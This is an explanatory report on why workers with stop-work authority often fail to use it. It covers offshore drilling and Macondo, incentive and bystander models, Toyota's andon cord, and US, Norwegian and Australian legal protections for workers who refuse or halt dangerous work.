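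Ratings like these may not closely match what happens on site. James (2023), in the master's thesis *To explore and critically analyse the relationship between a worksite's perceived safety*, used a questionnaire to measure safety climate, meaning how people at a workplace perceive its approach to safety, in eight organizations at three offshore worksites in the UK sector. The site with the worst safety performance, which had recently had an accident that caused someone to miss work, scored highest on all eight aspects measured. James suggests that good leadership after the accident may have raised the scores, and three sites are too few to establish a pattern.

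Workers on the Snorre A platform in the North Sea described rigorous risk assessments, good communication and compliance with rules in a survey about a year before an uncontrolled gas blowout there in 2004. According to NOPSEMA, investigators later found causes of the blowout among the things that had appeared as strengths in the survey. The auditors who visited the Deepwater Horizon a month before its blowout also found much to praise in the crew.

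### When researchers watch

Researchers can stage a hazard instead of relying on workers' memories. strategy+business' *Create a workplace where everyone feels comfortable speaking up* describes an experiment in which a researcher named Weiss had 27 physicians and 27 nurses work in pairs on three mock operations, using a lifelike dummy. In one of the three, a surgeon who was in on the study deliberately made fatal errors. Cameras recorded who spoke up, and half the nurses stayed quiet in each scenario.

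Weiss knew exactly when someone should speak up, so there was no need to estimate the number of occasions. But speaking up in an operating room differs from halting a job on a rig, and people may be bolder or more passive when they know the patient is a dummy. The experiment mainly makes it credible, without relying on participants' memories, that skilled people often say nothing about a serious error in front of them.

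Havinga and colleagues found that crews at a water utility often stopped jobs. One of the researchers spent three months at the utility and rode along with six crews, ten operators in all, who repaired burst mains, leaks and faulty valves. Operators who worked alone handed over at least part of the work to another crew on almost half of the jobs observed. Two-person crews with an excavator stopped less often, but still more than once a week on average. More than half of the days observed included at least one stopped job.

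Operators didn't find these decisions difficult. The dispatchers who assigned the jobs expected to get some back, and crews didn't have to persuade anyone that they were right. As part of learning the trade, new operators discussed with each other when to hand a job over. One told the researcher that people take you seriously if you stop because something feels unsafe. Operators also knew of colleagues who had stopped because of fatigue without getting into trouble.

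This is good evidence against the idea that workers are always reluctant to stop, but the researchers defined stopping broadly. They counted every case in which a crew decided, or even considered, not to finish a job at the assigned time with its usual people. Most of the stops had practical reasons: another crew had better tools or more people, the shift was about to end, or the repair would have cut off many customers' water around dinner time. Only one resulted from a safety checklist requirement, when an operator discovered that his job was inside a rail corridor and he needed a rail observer. Some of the other stops probably made the work safer too, since better equipment and rested workers reduce risk, but the operators did not think of them as safety decisions.

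Stopping also usually caused little disruption at the utility. A meter leaking onto grass can be left for another day, and a second crew may be available. Operators felt more pressure to continue if customers had no water or if stopping would leave an open hole in the street. A drilling crew has no second rig waiting to take over the well. The utility's figures are therefore a poor guide to how often people stop when a halt costs thousands of dollars an hour.

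Even a researcher watching the work may struggle to count missed stops. For example, a crew with older equipment was looking for a blockage near a house and realized that its method might damage the pipes. The crew considered handing the job to a team with newer equipment, then changed its plan to reduce the risk and carried on. Some observers would call this a missed stop, while others would say the crew had dealt with the hazard.

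### Testimony and audits

In January 2018 the National Academies held a workshop on giving offshore workers more say in safety. Much of what speakers said about stop-work authority came from their own recollections and opinions, with no count of stops to support it.

Some people in the industry have described workplaces where workers do use their authority to stop work. In the National Academies' *The Roles of Different Stakeholders* (2018), David Walker of Halliburton said he had worked with four organizations that "celebrate stop-work authorities that cost them millions of dollars". In the National Academies' *Lessons from Offshore Operations in Other Regions* (2018), Chris Connor, who managed the drilling rig West Leo, said a roustabout had called a time-out on him and a company vice president because they weren't wearing gloves. Connor had stressed the duty to stop at every meeting, and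 the rig rose from 17th to first of the 19 in its division in about 14 months. He had also tightened control of paperwork and helped to run leadership training, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from workers' readiness to stop.

Other speakers had seen the opposite. Tom Macrae, a drilling supervisor who had worked around the world for more than 30 years, said that crews in the Gulf of Mexico tended not to question authority. Michael Fry, president of Deepwater Subsea, recalled doing nothing during an incident on his first day offshore because everyone around him was standing still. Since he assumed that what he saw was normal, he probably would not have reported it in a survey that evening.

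Steve Rae described a survey that asked UK offshore workers about elected safety representatives and safety committees, run by an industry group set up in 2009. Workers considered both critical to their involvement in safety but said that companies applied the rules inconsistently. Rae gave no figures on stopping work.

US regulators have audit results, but these don't measure how often workers stop work. Stan Kaczmarek of BSEE wrote to the workshop that companies had largely taken steps to involve their workforce, though some audits had found gaps, such as missing signatures on job safety analyses or an employee without the training for an assigned task. An auditor can check from documents whether workers learned about stop-work authority. To judge whether workers use it, the auditor would also need to know what they saw and let pass. BSEE could in principle count the written restart decisions,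 but Kaczmarek gave no such figure. The count would also lack a denominator and miss brief stops that are never written up, such as a two-minute pause during a lift.

Deaths are much easier to count than uses of stop-work authority. Joseph Leimkuhler of LLOG Exploration, an oil company, told a workshop that the Gulf had seen a steady 1.5 deaths a year for every 50 working rigs since the early 1980s, according to the National Academies' *Current Systems for Worker Responses to Unsafe Conditions, Worker Interventions, and Reporting* (2018). He could calculate this rate because the industry knows the number of both deaths and working rigs. Near misses are harder to count, since a company may treat an event as a freak occurrence when it has also happened at ten others. Tom Knode of Athlon Solutions described a voluntary trial to pool near-miss reports across the industry. Pooling could help companies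 recognize hazards, but a report doesn't by itself show how many people had a chance to stop the work.

### Whether few stops mean few hazards

A low number of stops may be a sign that the work is safe. Eric Bertolet, a corporate safety manager quoted in Safety+Health, argues that workers should need stop-work authority only occasionally, and that frequent use points to a larger problem in the workplace. "We shouldn't provide unsafe work," he says. Crews have less reason to stop work when their employer plans jobs properly and maintains its equipment.

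Frequent stops may also reflect poor training rather than good safety practice. Fry testified that offshore workers now often lack confidence because they are poorly trained, so they tend to stop and call the office when they see a problem. That is safer than guessing, but a crew that understood its equipment might have fixed the problem without stopping.

A low count could mean that a site is safe, as Bertolet argues, but the Deepwater Horizon showed that a site with few stops can still be dangerous. Managers need evidence about hazards from other sources, such as unannounced inspections or a review of equipment faults. RAD's respondents, most of them in oil and gas services, said they saw three unsafe acts a week, so a typical site in that industry probably has something to stop, although many of those acts may have been minor.

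### How far "seldom used" holds up

The evidence is fairly convincing that workers notice many hazards and let them pass. RAD's respondents admitted to letting most unsafe acts pass, even though this was unflattering, and half of the nurses filmed in Weiss's experiment stayed quiet. The two studies have different weaknesses, so their rough agreement strengthens the evidence somewhat. Neither gives a precise rate that applies to drilling rigs.

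The claim that workers seldom use stop-work authority is stronger, and for now it is only plausible. It would be false at the water utility if every handover counted as a use. None of these studies measured how many stops took place offshore, or how many should have. RAD did its survey in 2010, so its figures can't show whether the 2013 rule changed anything. Testimony like Walker's is the only evidence on the kind of stop that was needed at Macondo, in which someone halts an expensive operation over a reading that senior colleagues have explained away.

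## Why people who may stop work often do not

Workers who notice a hazard and have permission to stop the job often keep working. One explanation is that stopping would do them more harm than good, even when it would be well worth it for their employer. They may also misread the warning signs, defer to people above them, leave the problem to others who have seen it, or have grown used to the danger. Several of these causes can affect the same person at once, but they call for different remedies.

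### The private cost of a false stop

Suppose a worker sees something that may be dangerous. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, b the worker's own gain from averting it, and k the worker's own penalty for a false stop. Stopping brings a gain of b if the hazard is real and costs k if it isn't, so a worker who weighs only these two things will stop if

p·b > (1 − p)·k

Say p is 2%, b is $100,000 and k is $5,000, perhaps from a lost bonus and a poorer chance of getting the next contract. The expected gain is $2,000 and the expected penalty is $4,900, so the worker carries on. If the hazard is real, carrying on would lose the employer $50 million, while a stoppage would cost it $200,000. Stopping would save the employer $1 million on average, five times the cost, so it should want the worker to stop.

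The worker decides to stop work once the penalty falls below about $2,041 ($2,000 divided by 0.98). The employer could instead reward anyone who stops work over a real hazard, but the reward would have to be $145,000 to change this worker's decision. At these odds, there are 49 false stops for every correct one, so cutting the penalty by $1 has the same effect on the decision as raising the reward by $49.

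A self-interested worker stops only if p is above k/(b + k), which is 4.8% here, while the employer benefits from any stop where p is above 0.4%. When p is between these figures, the worker carries on even though stopping would benefit the employer.

Workers do describe such penalties. *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) draws on ten focus groups in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. Participants mentioned fear of other people's reactions, doubts about their own credibility and worries about job security, according to a summary by Havinga and colleagues. The safety consultant Peter Furst writes in a commentary for the insurance publisher IRMI that a supervisor may later decide that a worker who stopped work overreacted. He recalls a construction safety manager who credited a stop-work policy with improving his company's safety record.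 The manager had introduced the policy about ten years earlier but could not remember anyone stopping work.

An employer can also penalize workers for not stopping. Havinga and colleagues point out that many stop-work policies oblige workers to stop, which gives the company grounds to blame them if an accident follows. In the calculation, avoiding that blame adds to b, but it adds little to the expected gain when an accident is unlikely. Workers may also see the obligation as a way of shifting responsibility onto them.

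The idea that people don't stop work because they fear the personal consequences works best for doubtful or minor hazards. A worker who thinks a friend may die will value preventing the death at far more than $100,000, so an awkward conversation or a lost bonus will hardly matter. The Deepwater Horizon crew's own lives were at stake, so fear of stopping work needlessly could have kept them quiet only if they also thought a blowout was very unlikely.

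### Signs with an innocent explanation

A reassuring explanation can change a decision without fully convincing anyone. If the worker in the example puts p at 10%, stopping is worthwhile because the expected gain is $10,000 and the penalty is $4,500. If a colleague then suggests a harmless cause and the worker's estimate drops to 2%, the worker carries on, still a little uneasy. The "bladder effect" explanation may have swayed some of the people in the drill shack at Macondo in this way.

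In *How to design a safety organization*, a chapter written after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, Woods (2012) argues that early signs of trouble are always uncertain and easy to explain away. He draws on studies in which professionals settled on one account of a situation and then missed or misinterpreted evidence against it. Skilled weather forecasters avoid this by starting their shift looking for the unsettled part of the day's weather and by following up small discrepancies even when they are busy. Less skilled forecasters mostly react to whatever comes up.

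This is hard to turn into a rule for stopping work, because most of the small discrepancies that the good forecasters chase turn out not to matter. A forecaster loses a few minutes on each, but a drilling crew that halted for every odd reading would get little done. Accident investigators know afterwards which reading mattered, and Woods acknowledges that the evidence looks much stronger to them than it did to the people at work.

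Ambiguity, too, is probably only part of the explanation. Some of the nurses who stayed quiet in Weiss's staged operations may have missed the fatal errors, but others presumably noticed them and were reluctant to correct a surgeon.

### Rank and contractor status

Safety manager Eric Bertolet told SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, that some workers hold back because they are new to the job or the crew, some because they feel intimidated, and some because colleagues tell them "this is how we've always done it". Furst (2022), in *The ‘stop work authority’ approach*, adds that a subcontractor's employee may assume they have no authority to stop a worker from another subcontractor. Both are practitioners giving their opinions, and neither gives figures.

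A new employee or a contractor may face a larger penalty for a false stop, because the employer or client can more easily do without them. They may also think it less likely that a stop is needed when someone senior isn't worried, which is often reasonable because the senior person usually knows more. Protecting them from punishment would reduce the penalty but would not make them more confident in their own judgment.

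Airlines have tried to train junior crew members to speak up. Early versions of crew resource management, which teaches flight crews to work together, strongly emphasized assertiveness. Havinga and colleagues report that some courses made people more willing to challenge a superior during training exercises. But researchers have not found that crew resource management as a whole improves safety, in aviation or elsewhere. Later work on assertiveness found that the listener, the mood of the group and company policy also mattered, so teaching a first officer what to say may not be enough if the captain does not listen.

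Rank made little difference to stopping at the water utility that Havinga and colleagues studied. Dispatchers accepted the on-site crew's view of what the repair needed because the crew knew most about the job. Rank also poorly explains the decisions of the two BP well site leaders at Macondo, who represented the client and had nobody above them in the drill shack. It might explain why the trainee or the contractors' junior staff stayed silent, if any of them had doubts.

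### Leaving it to someone else

The drill shack was crowded for part of that evening, which could have discouraged people from acting. In the late 1960s the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané found that people were less likely to help in an emergency when others were present. In one experiment Furst describes for IRMI, 70% of participants helped a woman in distress when they were the only witness, compared with about 40% when other people were there.

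*The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) lists three explanations that psychologists usually give for the bystander effect. Onlookers may fear looking foolish if they have misread the situation. They may also take other people's calm as evidence that nothing is wrong (pluralistic ignorance), or feel less responsible because others could act (diffusion of responsibility).

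A fourth explanation, from economics and sociology, applies even when nobody is confused or embarrassed. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game in which each of N people decides separately whether to act, and anyone who acts loses c. If at least one person acts, everybody gains b, which is larger than c. If nobody acts, nobody gains anything. Each person would rather act than see the group fail, but would prefer that someone else acted.

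Suppose all N people behave alike and each stays silent with probability q. Someone who acts is sure to end up with b − c. Someone who stays silent gets b unless all the others are silent too, which has probability q^(N−1), so silence is worth b·(1 − q^(N−1)) on average. In equilibrium the two choices must be worth the same, because otherwise everyone would prefer one of them. Setting them equal gives

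q^(N−1) = c/b

The probability that all N people stay silent is q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). If the burden of acting is a tenth of the benefit, the results are as follows.

| People who could act | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2% | 9.8% |

A larger group is less reliable, even though more people could act. Acting and staying silent are equally attractive to each person only when the chance that everyone else stays silent is 10%, whatever the group's size. As the group grows and each person becomes more likely to stay silent, the chance that nobody acts rises towards that 10%.

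Experiments support the prediction about individuals better than the one about groups. Campos-Mercade recruited 80 people in Copenhagen and gave some of them the chance to help a "victim" who lost a point every second for up to 20 seconds. Helpers gave up four points. When there was only one possible helper, 61% chose to help at once, compared with 18% when there were two and 11% when there were four. But victims received help in 75% of cases with one possible helper, 93% with two and 98% with four. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, also found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, but that larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer at all.

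Campos-Mercade attributes the better results for victims to differences between people. About 30% of his participants never helped, so a victim with a single onlooker had a substantial chance of getting someone who would not help, while a group of four almost always included somebody willing. Diekmann's equilibrium omits these differences. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2018) argue in *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in the Volunteer’s Dilemma* that mixed groups can avoid the problem.

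Group size may matter even less when people think the work is worthwhile. For *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) hired more than 2,000 people online to rate forum comments for hate speech. They then asked each team for one volunteer to rate more comments, which would earn every member a bonus. Between 51% and 55% of workers volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. Team size had an effect only in a further experiment, in which the researchers told workers that volunteering served no purpose beyond the money. Keeping a crew alive is clearly worthwhile, so the result gives some reason to doubt that large crews are especially passive. However, the volunteers were offering to do extra work, and none of them had to contradict a boss.

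Diekmann's game also leaves out uncertainty and conversation. Its players know that acting will help, so they have no reason to treat one another's silence as a sign of safety. On a rig, someone who sees ten calm colleagues may conclude that a reading is normal, so a large group could do worse than these experiments suggest. Talking can help because the group can agree on who will act, but at Macondo people talked for about an hour and the wrong explanation spread through the conversation.

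An employer can make people less likely to wait for each other by naming one person who must respond. If everybody expects the driller to stop the job, the driller has a reason to do it, because nobody else will. But the others may then stop watching, and the driller may miss something.

### Getting used to danger

Crews can also lose their sense of what is abnormal. Woods describes how people under pressure to produce give up small amounts of safety to meet urgent goals and struggle to see the margin shrinking. He compares safety to a shared fishery, where each boat's catch is sensible on its own but the catches together exhaust the stock. He argues that pressure to be "faster, better, cheaper" led NASA managers to accept greater risks without realizing it.

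A run of safe outcomes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a shortcut has a 0.5% chance of causing the $50 million accident each time a crew uses it, the expected loss is $250,000 per use, so a $200,000 stoppage would be worthwhile every time. Yet the crew would have a 61% chance of using the shortcut 100 times without an accident. After 100 safe uses, most of the crew would probably regard it as the normal way to do the job, and a newcomer who objected would have to argue against that record.

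Drift is hard to test as an explanation because it is easy to find after a disaster. Investigators look back through years of decisions and pick out the ones that reduced safety. Many organizations have presumably made similar compromises without an accident, but nobody investigates those cases. Woods's examples come from failures at NASA, so they show how drift can happen but not how often it leads to harm.

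### Making a stop cheap

Workers on Toyota's assembly lines report a problem by pulling a rope called the andon cord or, in some plants, pressing a button. This lights a lamp and calls a team leader. The line keeps moving until the vehicle reaches a fixed position, and stops there only if the worker and the leader haven't solved the problem. According to a 1992 Toyota booklet quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), the delay gives the supervisor time to help and keeps the workstations in step with one another when the line does stop.

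A worker can pull the cord to raise a doubt without automatically halting production. A needless pull takes a minute of a team leader's time, so k in the stopping calculation is close to zero, and even a small suspicion is enough reason to pull.

Workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pull the cord very often, though the figures conflict. In 2007 the BBC reported about 2,000 pulls a week there and two a week at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, according to Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007). Gemba Academy, which teaches Toyota-style manufacturing, cites the Kentucky plant's virtual tour for 5,000 pulls a day, more than ten times the rate the BBC reported. Both Kentucky figures are counts of calls for help, some of them about missing parts, and the line must have stopped much less often.

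Lean Blog attributes the difference between the companies to trust at Toyota and fear at Ford. That may be right, but two plants are too few to establish it. The Ford plant was new, and its workers may have had other ways to get help. The Toyota figures do show that people will raise doubts thousands of times a week when doing so is routine and brings help. The water utility provides similar evidence, since its crews handed jobs back without having to justify themselves.

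An offshore crew could copy part of this. During the long discussion at Macondo, the well was stable enough for someone to call an engineer on shore before anyone removed more mud. In a fast-moving emergency, a crew may not have time to call first. Whether a call helps also depends on how the helper responds. The senior men who stayed to help the Macondo crew fixed a real leak but missed the larger problem.

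### Backing people whose stop proves wrong

Even in a strict hierarchy, rank need not keep the most junior people from calling a halt. Havinga and colleagues cite a 1987 study of US aircraft carriers, in which Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts found that the lowest-ranking personnel could suspend flight operations and that this power was part of how safety was organized on board. But a carrier has no client paying by the day, and we can't tell from a description of how crews work how many accidents this power prevented.

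Stop-work authority does little good if people suffer for using it mistakenly. According to Havinga and colleagues, Woods argued in 2006 that an organization must support people who stop work for safety even when they turn out to be wrong. In the earlier example, where the risk is 2%, 50 stops would cost $10 million and prevent, on average, one $50 million loss. The employer should therefore want every stop, even though 49 out of 50 will be false alarms. A supervisor who judges each stop by its result will wrongly conclude that the worker has poor judgment.

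If stopping carried no penalty at all, a worker in the example would gain by stopping at any risk above zero, even below 0.4%, where a stop costs the employer more than it saves. Some workers might also use safety as an excuse to avoid an unpleasant job. A sensible compromise is to judge a stop by what the worker could see at the time. The worker then has to trust whoever judges it, so a supervisor whose schedule the stop has delayed is a poor choice.

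Woods's proposals for safety departments would help with this. He wants the departments to have their own funding, to have leaders who answer to someone outside the normal chain of command, and to stay involved in everyday decisions. Without that independence, he expects managers to listen to safety staff just after an accident and then push them aside as memories fade, because their questions pour "cold water" on production. He concedes that independence and involvement are in tension, and that he is asking company leaders to fund a group whose job is to question them. He bases his case on accident investigations and reasoning, not on a trial comparing companies that protected mistaken stops with companies that didn't.

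### Stopping unless someone shows the job is safe

An employer can also reverse the burden of proof by setting hold points, where work stops unless someone shows it is safe to continue. This matters most when the evidence is poor. If the risk is 2%, a worker probably can't show that the job is dangerous, but a manager can't show that the risk is below 0.4% either, so the decision will go against whoever has the burden of proof.

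A rule of this kind also spares the worker from making an accusation. Weber and colleagues found in focus groups that a specific procedure gave people a reason to cite when they wanted to stop. A worker can tell a client that the checklist requires a stop, which is easier than saying "I think you're wrong."

In practice, such rules can turn into paperwork. The water utility required crews to complete a checklist before certain hazardous jobs and to inspect their vehicles before each shift. If a check failed, the crew was supposed to fix the problem, get special permission or cancel the work. All but one of the crews that Havinga and colleagues followed said they could not meet at least one item on that day's checklists. Some ticked those items anyway, some left them blank and some marked them with a cross, but they all did the work in much the same way. One operator estimated that thorough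 vehicle checks could take a two-person crew two hours. Crews also said they lacked the skill to do some of the inspections properly.

The crews ignored requirements that no crew could meet because canceling the job would only pass it to colleagues who would face the same conditions. The repair inside a rail corridor was different because the company could make the job safer by sending an observer. The operator called it in without opening the checklist, so he evidently remembered the requirement and thought it made sense.

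This suggests reserving such rules for a few critical steps, with checks that crews can carry out and a practical way to proceed when a check fails. The pressure test at Macondo met most of that description, but the people who wanted to move on also decided whether the well had passed. Reversing the burden of proof would have helped only if someone else, who had nothing to gain from finishing that night, had to judge the proof against a written pass mark.

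## Legal protection for workers who stop or refuse dangerous work

An employer can promise not to punish workers who stop a job, but the workers have to trust it to keep that promise. Most US employees work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them for any reason that no law forbids. Anti-retaliation laws forbid some reasons, but whether one of these laws protects a worker who stopped a dangerous job depends on the industry and on exactly what the worker did.

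### Three protected acts

Reporting a hazard means telling a supervisor, a union or a regulator about it while the work continues. Refusing a task means declining to do it oneself, and halting work means making others stop as well.

Within a minute, a rigger on a building site might tell the foreman that a sling looks frayed, refuse to attach it to the load and signal the crane operator to stop. US law protects her for telling the foreman. It protects her refusal only if the danger was grave and urgent, and it generally doesn't protect the signal unless a rule or contract gave her the authority to stop the work. An employer that wanted to punish her could claim that it objected only to the signal.

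| US law | Reporting a hazard | Refusing a task | Halting other people's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational Safety and Health Act (most private employers) | Yes | In emergencies | No |
| National Labor Relations Act (employees acting together) | Yes | Yes, as a group | No |
| Mine Act (mines) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Energy Reorganization Act (nuclear industry) | Yes | If the task would break nuclear safety law | No |
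| Seaman's Protection Act (ships' crews) | Yes | If serious injury is likely | No |

A few safety rules give certain workers the power to halt work. The United Steelworkers' *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022), a guide for union negotiators, cites a federal rule that lets crane operators refuse to handle a load until a qualified person has decided it is safe. It also cites California's 2017 rule for oil refineries, under which every worker, including contractors' employees, may refuse a task that could reasonably cause death or serious harm, and may recommend shutting down a unit. Only the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order the shutdown, and doesn't need management's permission to do so.

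### Section 11(c) and its 30-day deadline

Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 is the main protection for US workers who raise safety concerns. It forbids employers to dismiss or discriminate against employees for making a complaint, taking part in proceedings under the Act or exercising any right the Act gives them. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace safety regulator in the Department of Labor, investigates alleged violations.

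A worker has 30 days after the punishment to complain to OSHA. *Exercise of any right afforded by the Act* (2019) and the sections after it in the Code of Federal Regulations allow OSHA to accept a late complaint in some circumstances, such as when the employer hid its reason for a dismissal. Waiting for the outcome of a union grievance doesn't excuse a late complaint.

Only the Department of Labor, not the worker, can sue the employer under section 11(c). *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, a briefing for employers by the law firm Conn Maciel Carey, describes the process. An investigator collects a statement from the employer, lets the worker respond and may interview witnesses. If the investigator finds reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated, the department's lawyers decide whether to sue. If OSHA dismisses the complaint, the worker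 can ask the agency to review its decision. The advocacy group Public Citizen considers section 11(c) "badly outdated" compared with the whistleblower laws Congress has passed since 2000 on subjects other than worker safety.

### When a worker may refuse

The Act doesn't mention refusing work. The Department of Labor's regulation, 29 CFR 1977.12, states that employees generally have no right to walk off a job because conditions may be unsafe. Paragraph (b)(2) makes an exception for emergencies, with these conditions:

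- The worker refuses in good faith and has no reasonable alternative.
- A reasonable person in the same position would conclude that there is a real danger of death or serious injury.
- The danger is too urgent for the usual enforcement process, such as an OSHA inspection.
- Where possible, the worker has asked the employer to correct the danger, and the employer has not done so.

A worker can meet these conditions and still be wrong about the danger, because the rule depends on what a reasonable person would have concluded at the time. But the rule offers little protection to someone who only suspects a hazard. In the earlier example of a hazard with a 2% chance of being real, the employer would gain from a stop, yet a judge might well decide that this was not a "real danger", leaving the worker unprotected.

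### Whirlpool v. Marshall

The Supreme Court reviewed this regulation in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). Whirlpool made household appliances at a plant in Marion, Ohio, where overhead conveyors carried parts. A wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor caught anything that fell, and maintenance workers climbed up to clear it. Several had fallen partly through the old mesh, and one had fallen to the floor and survived. Whirlpool began replacing the mesh with heavier wire in 1973. On June 28, 1974, a maintenance worker fell to his death through a section it had not yet replaced.

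The company then banned workers from stepping on the screen or its frame. On July 7, two maintenance workers, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, told the maintenance superintendent that the screen was still unsafe. Two days later they asked the plant's safety director how to contact OSHA. He told them they "had better stop and think about" what they were doing, but gave them the contact details, and Deemer called OSHA that day. On the next night shift their foreman walked on part of the frame and then ordered them onto a section of the old mesh, apparently against the company's ban. They refused. Whirlpool sent them home without pay for the last six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

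The Department of Labor sued on the men's behalf. The trial judge found that the danger was real and that the men had no reasonable alternative, but ruled that the department had no authority to create a right to refuse. An appeals court disagreed, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the regulation.

Whirlpool argued that Congress had rejected this right. While drafting the Act, Congress had dropped a proposal, nicknamed "strike with pay", that would have let workers stay away from toxic substances on full wages. It had also declined to let Labor Department officials close dangerous plants on their own authority. The Court replied that the first proposal dealt with hazards that persisted 60 days after an official finding, rather than with emergencies, and that Congress had mainly objected to the pay. Opponents of the second proposal had worried about the power of government officials,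 and the regulation did not give officials any power.

The Court distinguished the regulation from the power to close a plant by stressing how little the regulation allows. Workers can't order the employer to fix the hazard or "clear the dangerous workplace of others", and they risk dismissal if a court later finds that they acted unreasonably. The case therefore established a right to refuse dangerous work, but not stop-work authority. More than five years after the refusal, the justices left it to the trial court to decide whether the men should receive their six hours' pay.

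### Mines and nuclear plants

Miners have stronger protection. The Senate committee's report on the Mine Act of 1977 said the act should protect miners who refuse to work in conditions they believe are unsafe or unhealthy. The Supreme Court cited this history in Whirlpool. According to the United Steelworkers, miners must first notify the mine operator and give it a chance to deal with the problem. They have 60 days to complain of retaliation. If the complaint isn't frivolous, the Department of Labor must seek an order returning a dismissed miner to work while the case continues. If the department decides not to pursue the case, miners can take it to an independent review commission themselves.

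Temporary reinstatement matters because a dismissed worker may not be able to afford to wait two years for possible back pay. Workers who expect to keep receiving wages during the dispute have less to fear.

The Energy Reorganization Act protects nuclear workers who report a violation, or who refuse to take part in something that would break nuclear safety law and tell the employer why. Workers have 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor about retaliation. If the department hasn't issued a final decision within a year, the worker can take the case to federal court.

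### What covers offshore workers

The offshore stop-work rule gives workers no legal claim of their own if they are punished for stopping work. The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, found that the rule did not adequately prohibit retaliation, in a Macondo blowout investigation quoted by the United Steelworkers.

The Occupational Safety and Health Act does not apply to working conditions that another federal agency regulates, and offshore, that agency is usually BSEE or the Coast Guard. It is therefore doubtful whether section 11(c) of the Act would cover a complaint about, for example, a pressure test on a well.

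The Seaman's Protection Act may protect some workers better. It protects seamen who report safety violations to the authorities, and those who refuse a duty because they reasonably expect it to seriously injure them, other seamen or the public. A floating drilling rig generally counts as a vessel in US law, while a platform fixed to the seabed does not, so two people doing the same job on different structures could have different rights.

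In July 2010, three months after the Macondo blowout, the House of Representatives passed the Offshore Oil and Gas Worker Whistleblower Protection Act. It would have given all offshore oil and gas workers a claim against employers who punished them for raising safety concerns. The Senate never passed it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended. The 2013 rule made stop-work programs compulsory, but workers still did not have the claim that the House had approved.

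### What happens to complaints

OSHA publishes the outcomes of the cases it investigates. The table totals these outcomes for three of the laws over fiscal years 2018 to 2023. A different agency handles mining cases.

| Outcome | Occupational Safety and Health Act | Energy Reorganization Act | Seaman's Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA found for the worker | 105 (0.8%) | 2 (1%) | 2 (3%) |
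| Settled | 3,443 (27%) | 43 (27%) | 10 (16%) |
| Dismissed | 6,966 (54%) | 91 (57%) | 37 (61%) |
| Worker withdrew | 2,443 (19%) | 17 (11%) | 5 (8%) |
| Worker took the case to court | 0 | 6 (4%) | 7 (11%) |
| Total | 12,957 | 159 | 61 |

OSHA found for the worker in fewer than 1% of section 11(c) cases, and in only 12 of 2,688 in 2023. More workers than that get something, because employers facing strong complaints have good reason to settle. The table doesn't show what workers received in settlements, which could be anything from their job back to a small payment. It also doesn't separate workers who refused a task from the probably much larger number who reported a hazard.

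Nuclear workers were no more likely than others to get a finding or a settlement, although their law is stronger on paper. The stronger law may still be useful. It may discourage nuclear employers from retaliating in the clearest cases, or its longer filing deadline may bring in more weak complaints.

Most complaints never reach this stage. OSHA's budget request for 2027 reports that the agency received 14,125 complaints in fiscal 2025 under all 25 of the whistleblower laws it enforces. It opened cases on 3,352 of them, or 24%. Some of the rest belonged with other agencies.

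The Act sets a 90-day target for a decision, but under the regulations it is not binding. Cases still open in fiscal 2025 had been pending for an average of 151 days, down from 187 the year before. OSHA acknowledges that a large backlog could deter workers from pointing out hazards. Its whistleblower program shrank from 145 staff in 2023 to 114 in 2026. The budget request would cut it to 76 and move responsibility for every law except section 11(c), including the laws for seamen and nuclear workers, to a new Office of Civil Rights.

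### Norway's safety delegates

Under Norway's Working Environment Act, an elected safety delegate who believes that employees' lives or health are in immediate danger may halt the work if there is no other way to avert the danger at once. The halt can last until the labor inspectorate decides whether work may continue. The delegate is not liable for any loss the halt causes the company.

Norwegian law differs from the US offshore rule in two ways that should make stopping work easier. First, the delegate's legal role includes halting work, so a junior worker can take a doubt to someone whose job is to act on it. Second, the law doesn't oblige the delegate to stop work, which avoids the risk of blame that the Chemical Safety Board saw in the US rule. British rules likewise impose no duty on offshore safety representatives.

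Australia has a similar system, in which health and safety representatives can direct workers to stop work if the employer has not dealt with a danger. In the Australian Unions survey, 81% of offshore respondents said their workplace had a representative. Among workers on casual or fixed-term contracts, who probably need a representative most, 10% did not know whether they had one, compared with 5% of permanent staff.

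Safety delegates can use their power to halt work only if someone recognizes the danger. Norwegian delegates already had this power in 2004, when the Snorre A platform had a gas blowout.

### Union contracts

US unions can negotiate some protections that the statutes leave out. Employers with unionized workforces must bargain over health and safety, including stop-work authority, if the union asks. The United Steelworkers' guide prints clauses from several agreements.

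Under a 2021 agreement at the Delaware City refinery, any employee who believes in good faith that a job is unsafe can stop it and call a supervisor and a union steward. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to the department manager and the local union president, who report to the refinery manager. Nobody affected by the stop loses pay, even if there was no hazard. The federal refusal rule does not directly address penalties for stops that prove unnecessary.

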